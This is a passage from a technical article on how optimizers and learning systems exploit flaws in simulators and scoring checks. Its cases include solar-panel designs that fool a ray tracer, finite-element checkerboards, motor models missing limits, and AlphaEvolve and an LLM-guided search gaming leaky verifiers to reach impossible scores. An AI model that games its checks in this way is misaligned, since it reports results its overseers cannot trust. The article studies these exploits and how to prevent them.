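because the lowest possible path falls from a at slope L and then climbs to b at the same slope. With L = 2 and d = 0.1, a function that passes at every test point cannot fall below −0.1. To rule out negative values completely, the program can require a value of at least 0.1 at every test point. The sine function above has slopes of up to 31,416, so the bound excludes it.

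This guarantee makes the search slightly too cautious. The true optimum is 0, but the lowest average the search can reach is 0.05, with a zigzag that touches zero at each midpoint. A grid ten times finer reduces this loss to 0.005. The bound also has to hold by construction, for instance because the search can only propose functions of a certain form. Measuring the slope at the test points would not be enough, because the slope could still exceed the bound between them.

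### Checkerboards that look stiff

Structural engineers encountered this kind of exploit in topology optimization, in which a program decides where to put a limited amount of material so that a part deflects as little as possible under load. The program divides the available space into small finite elements and gives each a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). Its designs often contained patches of alternating solid and empty squares. Sigmund and Petersson (1998), in *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*, write that researchers once took these checkerboards for some kind of optimal microstructure. They credit Díaz and Sigmund (1995) and Jog and Haber (1996) with showing that the checkerboards' apparent stiffness came from bad numerical modelling.

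The error arises because the program calculates movement only at the corners of each square, four-node element and interpolates it across the rest. Two solid squares that touch at a corner share a node there, so they are firmly joined in the model. In a real elastic sheet, a joint with no width would deform without limit under any force, but four nodes per square cannot represent such intense deformation near a corner.

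The size of the error can be calculated for a whole checkerboard stretched evenly. The two solid squares at each node pull with equal force in opposite directions, so the nodes stay in balance. Each solid square then deforms as it would in a solid sheet, and the checkerboard has half the stiffness of solid material. Under the Hashin–Shtrikman bound, a standard limit on the stiffness of mixtures, a real sheet that is half holes and equally stiff in all directions can have at most a quarter of the solid material's stiffness.

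The scoring rule can further increase the advantage of the false stiffness. To get designs that are clearly solid or empty, many programs penalise intermediate densities by making an element's stiffness proportional to its density raised to a power p. If p = 3, material spread evenly at half density has 12.5 per cent of full stiffness, while the same amount in a checkerboard appears to have 50 per cent.

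Elements with eight or nine nodes reduce the error, because the extra nodes let the material deform more near the corners. But Sigmund and Petersson report that, under the power rule, these elements prevent checkerboards only if p is small enough, below 2.29 in one example. At p = 2.29, material spread evenly at half density has about 20 per cent of full stiffness, so a checkerboard of these elements presumably still appears about that stiff. These elements also take much more computing time.

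A filter is cheaper. At each round, the optimizer calculates a sensitivity for every element, which is how much the deflection would change if that element gained a little material. The filter replaces the sensitivity s of element k with a weighted average over nearby elements:

filtered sₖ = Σ Hᵢρᵢsᵢ / (ρₖ Σ Hᵢ)

Here ρ is density, and the weight H is the filter radius minus the distance to element k. Suppose the radius is 1.5 element widths and "empty" elements have a density of 0.001. In a checkerboard where every solid square has sensitivity s, the filter changes the solid squares' sensitivity to 0.48s and the empty squares' to about 520s. The optimizer therefore moves material into the empty squares, and the pattern disappears.

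The filter changes the direction of the search but leaves the faulty elements in place, so a checkerboard would still score too high if another search method proposed it. Sigmund and Petersson recommend the filter, which is simple and works well in practice, but describe it as purely heuristic. They warn that with such methods one "simply produces pictures that people want to see", without knowing what mathematical problem the pictures solve. They reject smoothing the finished image because it hides the checkerboard without correcting the design. Commercial software such as SIMULIA's Tosca Structure still includes a filter. *Settings of the Mesh Filter*, in the Tosca manual, explains that a checkerboard is "not a valid design".

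A slope bound, which lets density change only gradually from place to place, also works against checkerboards. In another 1998 paper, Petersson and Sigmund proved that it makes them arbitrarily weak as the mesh gets finer. However, the bound requires as many as two constraints per element, or 10,800 for a mesh of 5,400 elements, and they considered it too slow for practical design. Limiting the total length of the structure's edges adds only one constraint, but the mesh distorts that length. It turns a diagonal edge into a staircase, so a 45-degree edge measures 1.41 times its true length and the optimizer favors edges parallel to the mesh.

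Recalculating a fixed design's stiffness on a finer mesh is a better test for exploits in this field than running the search again on that mesh. A sound design should keep nearly the same stiffness, while a checkerboard should lose much of it. A new search is a poor test because it can change the design for legitimate reasons. In Sigmund and Petersson's example, the design for a beam has much more detail with 5,400 elements than with 600. Some of the added detail is legitimate, because dividing the same material around more and smaller holes generally makes a structure stiffer.

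### Solar panels that cast no shadow

Language-model search has found similar gaps in a simulation of light. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) describes a search for arrangements of solar panels that would collect more energy than a flat panel on the same roof. A language model repeatedly rewrote a program that listed the corners of triangular panels, and a simulator calculated how much energy the panels would collect in Boston on 21 June. Every six simulated minutes, the simulator updated the sun's position and traced a ray towards it from the centre of each small cell on each panel. If the ray hit another panel, the simulator counted the cell as shaded.

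The first search found designs that collected about four times as much energy as the flat panel. Some of their panels floated near the top of the permitted space with nothing holding them up. The model left out weight and support, so this exploit did not need a coarse grid. The researchers added a penalty for designs with any panel that was not connected to a panel on the ground through a chain of panels sharing corners. This check does not test strength, so a large panel hanging from one corner could pass.

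The next search found high-scoring designs with slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping panels. The simulator counted the same light several times in these designs. Suppose a flat panel has cells 10 centimetres wide and the sun is directly overhead. Strips 5 centimetres wide, placed above the boundaries between columns of cells, would shade half the panel without blocking any cell's central ray. The simulator would count the whole panel as lit and add the energy from the strips, for a total of 1.5 times the light that arrived.

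Tiny gaps between stacked panels also made the simulator's floating-point test miss the panel above. Brenner and colleagues do not explain the failure in detail, but ray-tracing programs often ignore hits very close to the start of a ray so that a surface doesn't shade itself. If this simulator did the same, ten tightly stacked panels could collect ten times the available light.

| Exploit | Patch | Score before the patch |
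|---|---|---|
| Floating tiers | Every panel must connect to the ground | About 4 times the flat panel |
| Slivers and stacked panels | Penalties for overlap | High, but not reported |
| Panels outside the permitted space, away from shadows | Limits on coordinates | Not reported |

After the patches, the best design collected 2.30 times as much energy as the flat panel, with a limit of five times the panel's area. With a limit of three times the area, the best design collected 1.99 times as much. The fall from 4 to 2.30 shows only roughly how much the exploits had added, because the searches may have had different area limits.

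A coding agent, working with a human expert, identified the exploits and wrote the patches, and the search then ran again. This can remove only the exploits that someone notices. Even with penalties for overlap, the simulator still uses one ray per cell, so strips far enough above a panel might go undetected. Using several randomly placed rays per cell would greatly reduce the gain from such strips. The program could also reject any design that absorbs more light than passes through its outline as seen from the sun.

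More rays would also help judge small legitimate gains. The winning design beat a human-designed open cube by only 2.9 per cent, and a finer simulation could show whether that difference is larger than the remaining error.

### AlphaEvolve and leaky checks

AlphaEvolve has exploited sample points in pure mathematics. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested it on 67 problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved the best known result on 23 of them and matched it on 36. It also found loopholes in what the researchers call "leaky" verifiers. Some of these verifiers checked a global condition, such as positivity, only at discrete points.

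The team does not say which problems involved the positivity loophole, but one problem shows how an optimizer could benefit from it. The score depended on the last point at which a function changed from negative to positive, and an earlier point was better, so a check that missed a later dip below zero would improve the score. The team tried both a fast verifier with loopholes and a slower one that used exact fractions.

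The best-described exploit comes from the first problem the team attempted. It concerns how much a function overlaps with a shifted copy of itself:

overlap at shift t = ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx

The task was to maximize the ratio of the smallest overlap, for shifts between 0 and 1, to the square of the area under |f|. Mathematicians had already proved that this ratio cannot exceed 0.411. When AlphaEvolve could propose any function, it always eventually found a highly irregular one that exploited errors in the numerical integration and got an impossibly high score.

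Georgiev and colleagues do not give the functions, but a single spike shows how such an exploit can work. Suppose a program estimates an area by adding up sampled heights and multiplying the sum by the sample spacing, 0.01. A spike 1,000 high and 0.0001 wide has an area of 0.1, but the program calculates 10 if a sample point lands on the spike and zero if none does. A search could therefore place spikes where they raise the estimated overlap but add little to the estimated area under the function.

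The researchers write that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions with a fixed step width. The overlap then changes linearly as the shift moves between consecutive multiples of the step width, so its minimum must occur at one of those multiples. The program can check them all, calculating each overlap by simple addition, so an optimizer can't exploit the shifts in between.

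Step functions worked well on related problems. On one, AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound from 0.9016 to 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps. That function is also highly irregular, so irregularity alone is not evidence of an exploit.

For another problem, the researchers let AlphaEvolve choose the step width. This was safer than letting the vibrating soft robots lengthen their own time step, because the program scored the step function itself, not as an approximation to a smoother one. A coarse grid could therefore produce a poor function but not an impossible score. AlphaEvolve found the known best answer, a bell curve, within a few attempts.

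### When sampling is safe

Testing only some points can also hide what the optimizer is searching for. Georgiev and colleagues also looked for a counterexample to Schmeisser's conjecture. It implies that if all of a polynomial's roots lie within a circle of radius 1, then every point in the region spanned by the roots is within a distance of 1 of a critical point, where the polynomial's derivative is zero. Their program tested only selected points in the region, so it could miss a counterexample. But if any tested point was too far from the critical points, the polynomial would be a real counterexample, apart from rounding error. AlphaEvolve found none. Similarly, a simulated crash at one sampled state shows that the modelled system can crash, but even if a thousand samples are safe, the system may still crash from a state that wasn't tested.

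Sampling is riskier when a score depends on the highest or lowest value anywhere. In another problem, AlphaEvolve chose polynomials with coefficients of 1 or −1 and tried to keep their size from getting too small, or too large, anywhere on the unit circle. The team sampled the circle during the search and checked the results on a finer mesh afterwards. Because every coefficient is 1 or −1, the size of a degree-100 polynomial can change by at most 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 per radian. The score is the size divided by √101, so about 160,000 evenly spaced points are enough to guarantee it to within 0.01.

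In a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, AlphaEvolve searched for the largest rigid shape that could pass through a corridor with two turns. It proposed a path, and the scoring program removed any part of the shape that would leave the corridor. This scoring could miss errors through gaps in both space and time. If the program had tested only a few positions along the path, the shape could have cut through a wall between those positions. So the team used very small movements and counted only the cells of the shape that provably stayed inside throughout. This gave a volume of at least 1.81, compared with an estimate of 1.84 for the whole shape. The lower figure still exceeded the estimated volumes of the two earlier candidates, 1.74 and 1.77.

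## What do simplified fluids, air and soft bodies allow that real ones do not?

After Sims gave his swimmers a better integrator, their water still consisted of a single formula. Each exposed surface of a moving limb felt the force

F = −k × A × vₙ

where A is the surface's area, vₙ is its speed in the direction it faces, and k sets how thick the water is. The water itself never moved. Sims described this as a simple approximation that was good enough for realistic-looking swimming.

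The formula cannot create energy. Its force always opposes the surface's motion, so the water only absorbs energy, at a rate of kAvₙ² watts. The errors are model omissions that affect how hard a limb can push against the water and how much effort the push takes.

### Strokes that work too well

Real water keeps moving after a limb pushes it. Suppose a swimmer sweeps a row of flippers backward at 1 metre per second, and the first one leaves a wake moving backward at 0.5 metres per second. The second flipper moves at only 0.5 metres per second relative to the water around it, so Sims's formula would give it half the force if it used that relative speed. His simulator instead gives the full force to that flipper and every one behind it. Some of his swimmers evolved large numbers of similar flippers, and the extra ones would probably have added less in a real pool. The formula also leaves out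 the help that wakes can give a swimmer, such as the energy fish can recover from passing vortices.

A limb that speeds up in water must also speed up the water around it, so it behaves as if it had extra mass, called added mass. A disc 10 centimetres in radius and 1 centimetre thick, as dense as water, has a mass of 0.31 kilograms, but its added mass when it moves face-on is about 2.7 kilograms. Drag aside, a muscle needs nearly ten times as much force to reverse this disc in real water as in Sims's simulated water, which leaves out added mass. The simulation therefore made rapid flapping with broad, thin limbs much too easy.

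At the size and speed of a fish, drag grows roughly with the square of speed, but in Sims's formula it grows in proportion to speed. If the two agree at 0.5 metres per second, Sims's formula gives a quarter of the real drag at 2 metres per second and four times the real drag at 0.125. A fast body with slow, broad paddles benefits from both errors, because the body meets too little resistance and the paddles meet too much. The formula also rules out a stroke that works in real water. A paddle that sweeps back fast and returns slowly at the same angle produces a net push when drag grows with the square of speed. In Sims's formula the impulses from the two sweeps cancel, because each depends only on the distance the paddle travels.

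Taylor and Massey used the square law when they rebuilt Sims's system, but applied it only to the part of a limb's velocity perpendicular to its long axis. A straight rod that moves along its own axis in this water never slows down. A snake made of many short limbs can slide along the track of its own head without resistance, so it can swim as fast as waves pass down its body. For a thin body with small waves and linear drag, a standard formula gives

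swimming speed ÷ wave speed = (r − 1)ε / (1 + rε), with ε = 2π²(b/λ)²

where b is the height of the waves, λ is their length, and r is the resistance to sideways motion divided by the resistance to lengthwise motion. For a microscopic swimmer r is about 2. If b is a tenth of λ, it swims at 14 per cent of the wave speed. At r = 20 the figure is 76 per cent, and with no lengthwise resistance it is 100.

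Many of Taylor and Massey's evolved swimmers were snake-like. The drag formula may partly explain this, but their genetic system also made it easy to repeat a body part, which produces chains however the water is simulated.

### Formulas for wings and hulls

Many simulators treat water and air as motionless. The *Fluid forces* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation says that full fluid simulation would be too slow and offers two "stateless" models, in which the force depends only on how the body is moving. The simpler model replaces each body with a box and applies drag to the box's faces in proportion to the square of their speed, plus a viscous term for small, slow bodies. The second uses ellipsoids and also includes lift and added mass. Both models suit compact bodies moving through undisturbed fluid but cannot represent how one limb's wake affects another limb.

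The simpler model infers the size of the box from the body's mass and rotational inertia. This works for a solid block of uniform density. But moving three-quarters of the mass to the centre cuts the inertia to a quarter, which halves each side of the box and cuts drag to a quarter, even though the body's outer shape hasn't changed. A search that could move ballast could exploit this error to reduce drag. *Learning-based Trajectory Tracking for Bird-inspired Flapping-Wing Robots* (2024) limits this risk by using ellipsoids for the wings and tail and the box only for the main body, where air forces are relatively small.

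MuJoCo's developers chose drag terms that may overestimate how much energy the fluid absorbs, partly because drag makes the simulation more stable. They call this choice conservative, which is true for a glider scored on distance, but excess drag would help a parachute or a swimmer whose paddles get their thrust from drag. The same chapter gives water a viscosity of 0.89 × 10⁻⁴ m²/s, a hundred times the real kinematic value. The viscous formula needs dynamic viscosity, about 0.89 × 10⁻³ in standard units, so a user who copied the printed number would get a tenth of the correct viscous resistance. This would hardly affect a fish-sized robot, but a microscopic one would swim too easily.

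Gazebo, another robot simulator, models underwater vehicles with equations that include added mass and damping, and accounts for currents by using the vehicle's speed relative to the water. The coefficients are specific to one hull, so an optimizer that changes the hull without updating them will score the new shape with the old shape's drag. This matters more as optimizers begin to design bodies as well as controllers. *Co-Design of Aeroelastic Systems with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses MuJoCo to design flexible aircraft and their controllers together.

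Flapping wings are harder to simulate. A full fluid calculation takes hours per wingbeat, according to *FlapSim* (Mingshan He, 2026). A blade-element model instead divides the wing into strips and calculates the force on each from its current speed and angle to the air. The model is "quasi-steady", meaning that it calculates the force as if each strip had been moving that way for some time. The lift coefficients usually come from experiments with a flapping model of an insect wing, where a vortex along the front edge keeps lift high even at 45 degrees. If a wing moves straight ahead at that angle, the vortex soon breaks away and much of the lift is lost, but the formula still gives the high lift. A search for good gliders could exploit this error.

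FlapSim's simplest model goes further and replaces the wingbeat with its average. Lift is 0.000185 newtons times the square of the flapping frequency in hertz, so the 30-gram test robot hovers at about 40 hertz. The model takes a step every millisecond and applies a new frequency at once. A controller that alternated between 20 and 60 hertz at every step would keep the average frequency at 40 hertz but produce 25 per cent more lift, because the average of the squared frequency would rise from 1,600 to 2,000. A real wing takes 25 milliseconds to complete one beat at 40 hertz, so it could not change frequency every millisecond. One of FlapSim's extended models delays changes in frequency with a time constant of 12 milliseconds, which would remove practically all of the gain.

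The averaged model also ignores wind. In 48 test scenarios it scored 0.66 for agreement with the blade-element model, which takes 20 times as many steps. A version that includes wind and the variation within each wingbeat scored 0.97 and still ran 68 times as fast as the blade-element model. Neither score measures the gap to a real robot, as He makes clear, because the blade-element model is also simplified. It leaves out added mass and the extra lift from wing rotation because FlapSim's formulas for these gave the robot impossible average forces, some negative.

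Fluid solvers that divide the water into a grid let it move, but a coarse grid smears out the motion. The simplest of these solvers add a false viscosity of about half the flow speed times the cell width. At 1 metre per second with 1-centimetre cells, that is 0.005 m²/s, which is 5,000 times the viscosity of water and roughly that of honey. Large, slow currents may still look right, but a fin a few cells wide pushes against the water as if it were honey, and the wake that should disturb the next fin dies away too soon.

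### An airfoil with six bumps

*Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (Drela, 1998) describes a related problem in aircraft design. Drela tried to improve the DAE-11, a wing section he had designed for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. He used an optimizer to minimize drag at a single lift coefficient, a measure of lift relative to the wing's size and speed. With no limits on shape, the wing became too thin to build, because the flow equations leave out structural strength. Drela then fixed the wing's thickness at two points, its angles at both edges, and its tendency to pitch.

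According to Drela, the optimizer cut the wing's predicted drag by 13 per cent, although the coefficients he prints imply 16. At low speeds, air separates from the upper surface and then reattaches, trapping a bubble of stagnant air, and turbulent mixing where the air reattaches causes drag. The optimizer reduced this drag by adding a bump that filled the bubble. The bubble moves when the lift coefficient changes, and the bump increased drag at lift coefficients away from the chosen one. When Drela scored the wing at two lift coefficients, the optimizer produced two bumps, and at six it produced six.

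A second wing section, for flight near the speed of sound, showed the same pattern. The optimizer cut drag by 37 per cent at Mach 0.74 by shaping the surface so that no shock wave formed. At lower speeds a strong shock appeared and drag rose well above that of the original wing. When the score covered four speeds, the optimizer produced a wing with a slight bump at each of the four shock positions.

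Drela writes that the optimizer gave the "demonstrably correct answer" and blames the way he had posed the problem. By the perfect-simulator test, the bumps are mostly not exploits of bad physics, since an exact flow calculation at the same six lift coefficients might well reward them too. They resemble the functions that dip below zero between test points, except that the points here are flight conditions rather than positions. Errors in the physics may still play some part. Each bump must only just reach the air above the bubble, and where that air turns turbulent is one of the harder things to predict, partly because a little dirt on the wing can change it.

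Drela's remedy is to sample about as many flight conditions as the shape has free parameters, so that the bumps merge into a smooth surface. Doubling the number of parameters roughly quadruples the computation, because the number of optimization steps also grows with the number of parameters. Limiting the curvature of the surface takes less computation, but may exclude good designs.

### Bodies made of springs, cells and particles

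A soft body can deform in infinitely many ways, so simulators divide it into pieces. The simplest models join point masses with springs, and work well while the body keeps roughly its original shape. But the springs resist only changes in length. If a hard landing drives one corner of a four-cornered cell through the opposite face, the cell ends up inside out with every spring at its natural length, so no force turns it back.

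Spring networks also model volume changes incorrectly. When a rubber block stretches by 10 per cent, it narrows by nearly 5 per cent and keeps its volume. A network of springs that is equally stiff in all directions narrows by only 2.5 per cent, so its volume grows by about 4.6 per cent. Underwater, a simulated creature could gain energy from this error. Suppose a 1-litre creature stretches at a depth of 10 metres, floats up, contracts at the surface and sinks again. Because it displaces an extra 46 millilitres of water on the way up, buoyancy does 4.5 joules more work on it. In real water, expanding at depth would take 4.5 joules more than expanding at the surface, because the pressure is higher. If a simulator includes buoyancy but not the work done against pressure, the creature gains a net 4.5 joules per trip.

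Voxel models build the body from small cubes joined by springs or flexible beams. They are accurate when neighbouring cubes bend only slightly relative to each other, and a sharp fold between two cubes is outside that range. Many have muscles that swell on command, as Cheney's did. Real muscle keeps almost the same volume when it contracts, so a swelling voxel needs something like an air pump. In water, a swelling voxel could also use the same buoyancy trick.

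The material point method represents a body as a cloud of particles but calculates their motion on a grid. At each step, the program transfers the particles' momentum to nearby grid points, updates the velocities there, and uses the results to update the particles' velocities. The method works well for materials that deform a lot, such as mud and snow. But in the basic version, everything near a grid point shares one velocity, so two bodies less than about a cell apart move as if glued together. With a 1-centimetre grid, a soft finger could lift an object just by touching the top of it. Giving each body its own velocity at the grid points, with an explicit rule for contact and friction, prevents this.

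These soft-body exploits follow from the equations, and a search might find them. Cheney's vibrating robots did not rely on any of them.

### When the exact equations fail

Most of the fluid models above are shortcuts for the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to a continuous fluid. For a fluid of constant density they read:

ρ(∂u/∂t + u·∇u) = −∇p + μ∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is velocity, p is pressure, ρ is density, μ is viscosity and f is any outside force. The left side of the first equation is mass times acceleration for a small volume of fluid, and the second equation keeps that volume constant. An exact solution would include the wakes, vortices and added mass that Sims left out, but it could still differ from how a real fluid behaves.

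In September 2026 an AI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth outside force. A vortex spirals inward, stretching and speeding up without limit, while its total energy stays finite. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* compares it to water circling a bathtub drain, if the water could keep accelerating forever. In November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, relying heavily on AI, proved that this can also happen with no outside force. According to Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they numerically built an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies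 close to it. The proof checker Lean has confirmed both results.

A simple scaling argument shows how speed can grow without limit on finite energy, though neither proof uses this construction. A vortex's energy depends on its speed squared times its volume, so if its speed doubles each time all its dimensions halve, its energy halves too. The table shows this for a vortex in water that starts 1 millimetre wide with a speed of 1 metre per second.

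| Width | Speed | What the equations leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1 m/s | Nothing important |
| 0.07 millimetres | 14 m/s | Pressure falls by about an atmosphere, and vapour bubbles can form |
| 0.0007 millimetres | 1,400 m/s | Near the speed of sound, water's density changes |
| 0.3 nanometres | 3 million m/s | The vortex is as small as a water molecule |

OpenAI points out that a model would have to follow individual particles to continue past the breakdown. In water near the surface, the equations would already omit something important at 14 metres per second.

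The practical consequences are small. Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon, a few days before the first proof appeared, that the limits of computational fluid dynamics are already well understood and that a blowup would not radically change how anyone models weather or climate. No known exploit involves a blowup, and a solver with a finite grid could not represent a vortex smaller than its cells. A simulator of swimming robots can handle the much more common failure in the second row by calculating the lowest pressure in the flow and rejecting any trial where that pressure would have made real water start to boil.

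## What happens when motor limits, energy costs and wear are left out?

In many simulators, motors never overheat, batteries never run down and gears never wear out, because the equations don't include these effects. These model omissions let a controller use force, power or durability that no real machine has. Shortening the time step doesn't correct the omissions, and the simulator can't be used to detect them because its equations have no terms for the missing effects.

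### Riding on boxes

Seekers in hide-and-seek could surf on boxes because the simulator omitted a reaction force. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* explains that an agent moved by choosing a horizontal force on its own body and turned by choosing a torque. It could also grab a nearby object, which then moved with it.

The hiders learned to build shelters after about 25 million games. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders soon learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. After 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, grab the box beneath them and ride it to the shelter, where they were high enough to get over the walls. The researchers had expected no new strategies after the hiders learned to lock the ramps.

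A real rider can't do this by pushing steadily. If the rider pushes forward with 100 newtons, the rider's feet must push the box backward with 100 newtons, so the forces cancel and the box stays where it is. The simulator applied the forward force to the agent but did not apply the backward force to anything. If friction with the floor was 40 newtons, the agent and box together would accelerate under the remaining 60. After two seconds they would have gained 120 kilogram-metres per second of momentum, which breaks conservation of momentum because nothing in the simulated world would have lost momentum to supply the 100-newton push.

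Leaving out a runner's backward push on the ground makes almost no difference when an agent runs across the floor, because the Earth is too heavy to move noticeably. The omission became useful only when an agent stood on something movable. The seekers took roughly 250 million games to discover this after the hiders began locking the ramps, so even a very long run without an exploit is weak evidence that none exists.

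The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter, but teams of one or two often ran out of time. A more reliable remedy would be to let an agent push only when touching something, and to apply the opposite force to whatever it touches.

### What a motor can deliver

Suppose a simulator limits the torque at a robot's knee to 20 newton-metres but sets no other limit. A controller can then apply the full torque while the knee turns at 30 radians per second. Power is torque times speed, so the knee delivers 600 watts. If the real motor can deliver only 200 watts, the simulated knee delivers three times the power that the real one can, even though it never exceeds its torque limit.

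The torque of an electric motor also falls as it speeds up. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply, which leaves less voltage to drive current through its windings. For an ideal direct-current motor,

torque = K(V − Kω)/R

where V is the supply voltage, ω is the motor's speed, R is the electrical resistance of its windings, and K is the torque per ampere. If the torque is 20 newton-metres at standstill and falls to zero at 40 radians per second, the motor's greatest power is 200 watts, at 20 radians per second. At 30 radians per second it can produce only 5 newton-metres, a quarter of what the simulator allows.

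Heat imposes another limit, because the windings produce heat in proportion to the square of the torque. This motor produces 800 watts of heat when it holds 20 newton-metres at standstill, and 50 watts when it holds 5. A real motor might survive 800 watts for a moment but not for a minute. To represent this limit, a simulator has to track the motor's temperature as well as its present torque and speed.

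Motors that share a battery also affect each other. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) describes a small two-legged robot with 14 joints. When all of them draw current, the battery's voltage can drop from 7.4 to 6.0 volts, which cuts each joint's peak torque by 19 per cent. A simulator that treats the joints separately would let them all use their full torque at once.

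Real gears add friction and play, and commands take time to reach the motor. A controller trained in a simulator without this delay can correct errors with quick, strong movements. On a real robot, the same corrections arrive late and can make a leg shake.

### Getting robots to run outside the simulator

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, trained controllers for Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors. At first, their simulator modeled the motors as meeting a target angle and speed regardless of voltage, and it delivered commands and sensor readings instantly. The simulated robot learned to walk slowly, but the real one fell immediately.

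The researchers then added the motor equation above, but controllers that worked in simulation often made the real robot sink down or fail to lift its feet. At high currents, a real motor's torque stops rising in proportion to the current, so they added a curve to model this. They also measured the delays, which were 3 milliseconds for the motor-control circuit and typically 15 to 19 for the computer running the neural network. With these changes, Minitaur learned to gallop at 1.34 metres per second in simulation and 1.18 in reality. Controllers trained without either the motor model or the delays did not work on the robot, and random pushes during training did not make up for the missing physics.

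Some motors are too complicated to model with a few equations. ANYmal, a larger four-legged robot, has a spring in each of its 12 joint drives, and an earlier model of these drives had nearly a hundred parameters. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) used less than four minutes of recordings from the real robot to train a small neural network that predicts each joint's torque from its recent speeds and position errors. Controllers trained with this network ran at 1.58 metres per second in simulation and 1.5 in reality. Controllers trained with ideal motors, or with a hand-tuned model of the drives, could not take a single step on the real robot without falling.

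The network was less accurate when a trained controller chose the movements. Its average error was 0.74 newton-metres on held-out recordings like those used to train it, and 0.97 on recordings of trained controllers. Assuming ideal motors gave much larger errors, of 3.55 and 5.74. Hwangbo and colleagues assumed that each joint's drive behaved independently, so their network could not represent how joints sharing a battery can weaken each other. Other researchers have since used learned motor models for an excavator's hydraulics. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) extends such models to robots with artificial muscles.

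The learned approach usually needs torque measurements, which many robots can't provide. Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, fitted a simpler model to Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot. They adjusted eight numbers describing joint friction and the knees' torque and speed limits until simulated movements resembled recorded ones. In the fitted model, a knee can produce 97 newton-metres at speeds up to 9.5 radians per second. Its maximum torque then declines, reaching zero at 25 radians per second. If the decline is linear, the knee's peak power is about 980 watts. Separate limits of 97 newton-metres and 25 radians per second would have allowed 2,430 watts.

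The new limits raised the real Spot robot's top speed from 3.8 to 5.2 metres per second, because the controller had learned movements that the robot's motors could perform. Miller and colleagues left out limits on how the robot distributes electrical power between its motors, and the real legs still swung forward more slowly than the simulated ones.

At higher speeds, even the straight-line motor model overstates the available torque. In *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained BlackPanther2, a 36.5-kilogram four-legged robot. In its motors, the current that produces torque also induces a second voltage at right angles to the useful one. The two voltages combine by Pythagoras's theorem, and their total cannot exceed what the battery supplies. If the second voltage takes up 60 per cent of the limit, for example,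 only 80 per cent remains for producing torque.

Tao and colleagues trained controllers with three motor models, using the same reward and amount of training, then tested them in a second simulator with realistic limits. The controller trained with separate limits on torque and speed reached 11.0 metres per second, the one trained with the straight-line model 11.7, and the one trained with the full model 12.4. They explain that the first controller had learned to use torque that the motors could not produce. When the second simulator's limits cut off that torque, the robot lost power and pitched back and forth.

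| Robot | Motor model used in training | Simulated speed | Real speed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitaur (2018) | Voltage, torque curve and delays | 1.34 m/s | 1.18 m/s | 12% |
| ANYmal (2019) | Neural network trained on recordings | 1.58 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 5% |
| Hound (2025) | Torque limit that depends on speed | 6.5 m/s | 5.9 m/s | 9% |
| BlackPanther2 (2026) | Full voltage limit and magnetic saturation | 12.4 m/s | 11.65 m/s | 6% |

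Tao and colleagues list two other sets of controllers that lost 32 and 39 per cent of their simulated speed outdoors. The robots and test surfaces varied, so the motor models may not explain all of that difference. BlackPanther2 ran faster on a treadmill than in simulation, reaching 13.2 metres per second with no headwind.

Only some of the failures in these studies were clearly exploits. A robot that shakes and falls because its simulator left out delays may have gained nothing from the omission during training. Minitaur's first simulator seems to have slowed the robot down, because its default motors resisted movement too much. The controller that relied on impossible torque is a clearer example of an exploit, because it learned to run in a way that only the wrong motor model allowed.

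### Penalties and limits

Researchers often subtract a penalty for effort from the score instead of modelling the motor's limits. This is easier, but it doesn't prevent excessive effort. An optimizer will still use excessive effort if the extra speed raises the score by more than the penalty lowers it.

Suppose the robot with the 200-watt motor needs 100 watts to run at 1.7 metres per second, 200 watts to run at 2, and 600 watts, more than its motor can supply, to run at 3. Its score is its speed minus a penalty for each watt it uses.

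| Power | Score with penalty of 0.001 per watt | With 0.0027 | With 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 W | 1.60 | 1.43 | **1.30** |
| 200 W | 1.80 | **1.46** | 1.20 |
| 600 W | **2.40** | 1.38 | 0.60 |

The smallest penalty lets the robot exploit the missing motor limit, and the largest makes it run more slowly than it could. Only penalties between 0.0025 and 0.003 select the best speed the real motor can reach, and a different task or slope would need a different range. Limiting the simulated motor to 200 watts selects that speed without any penalty.

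The experiments on real robots fit this pattern. Tan and colleagues penalised energy use in all their training, but the controllers still failed on the robot when the simulator left out the motor model or the delays. Tao and colleagues penalised the power used by the joints in all three versions of their motor model, but very lightly. Using 10,000 watts would have reduced the reward at each step by 0.01, while matching the commanded speed could add up to 1. The controller still learned to use impossible torque.

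A penalty can also be based on the wrong measure of effort. Tan and colleagues penalised mechanical power, which is zero when a joint holds still. The motor in the earlier example could produce 800 watts of heat while holding a robot in a crouch, and none of that heat would count towards this penalty. A penalty on the square of the torque would at least discourage the crouch.

Penalties work well for discouraging behaviour that the real machine is capable of but its owner doesn't want. Minitaur's learned gallop used 189 watts, compared with 290 for a gait tuned by experts, at almost the same speed. The real robot could perform both gaits, so the energy penalty only had to favour the one that used less power.

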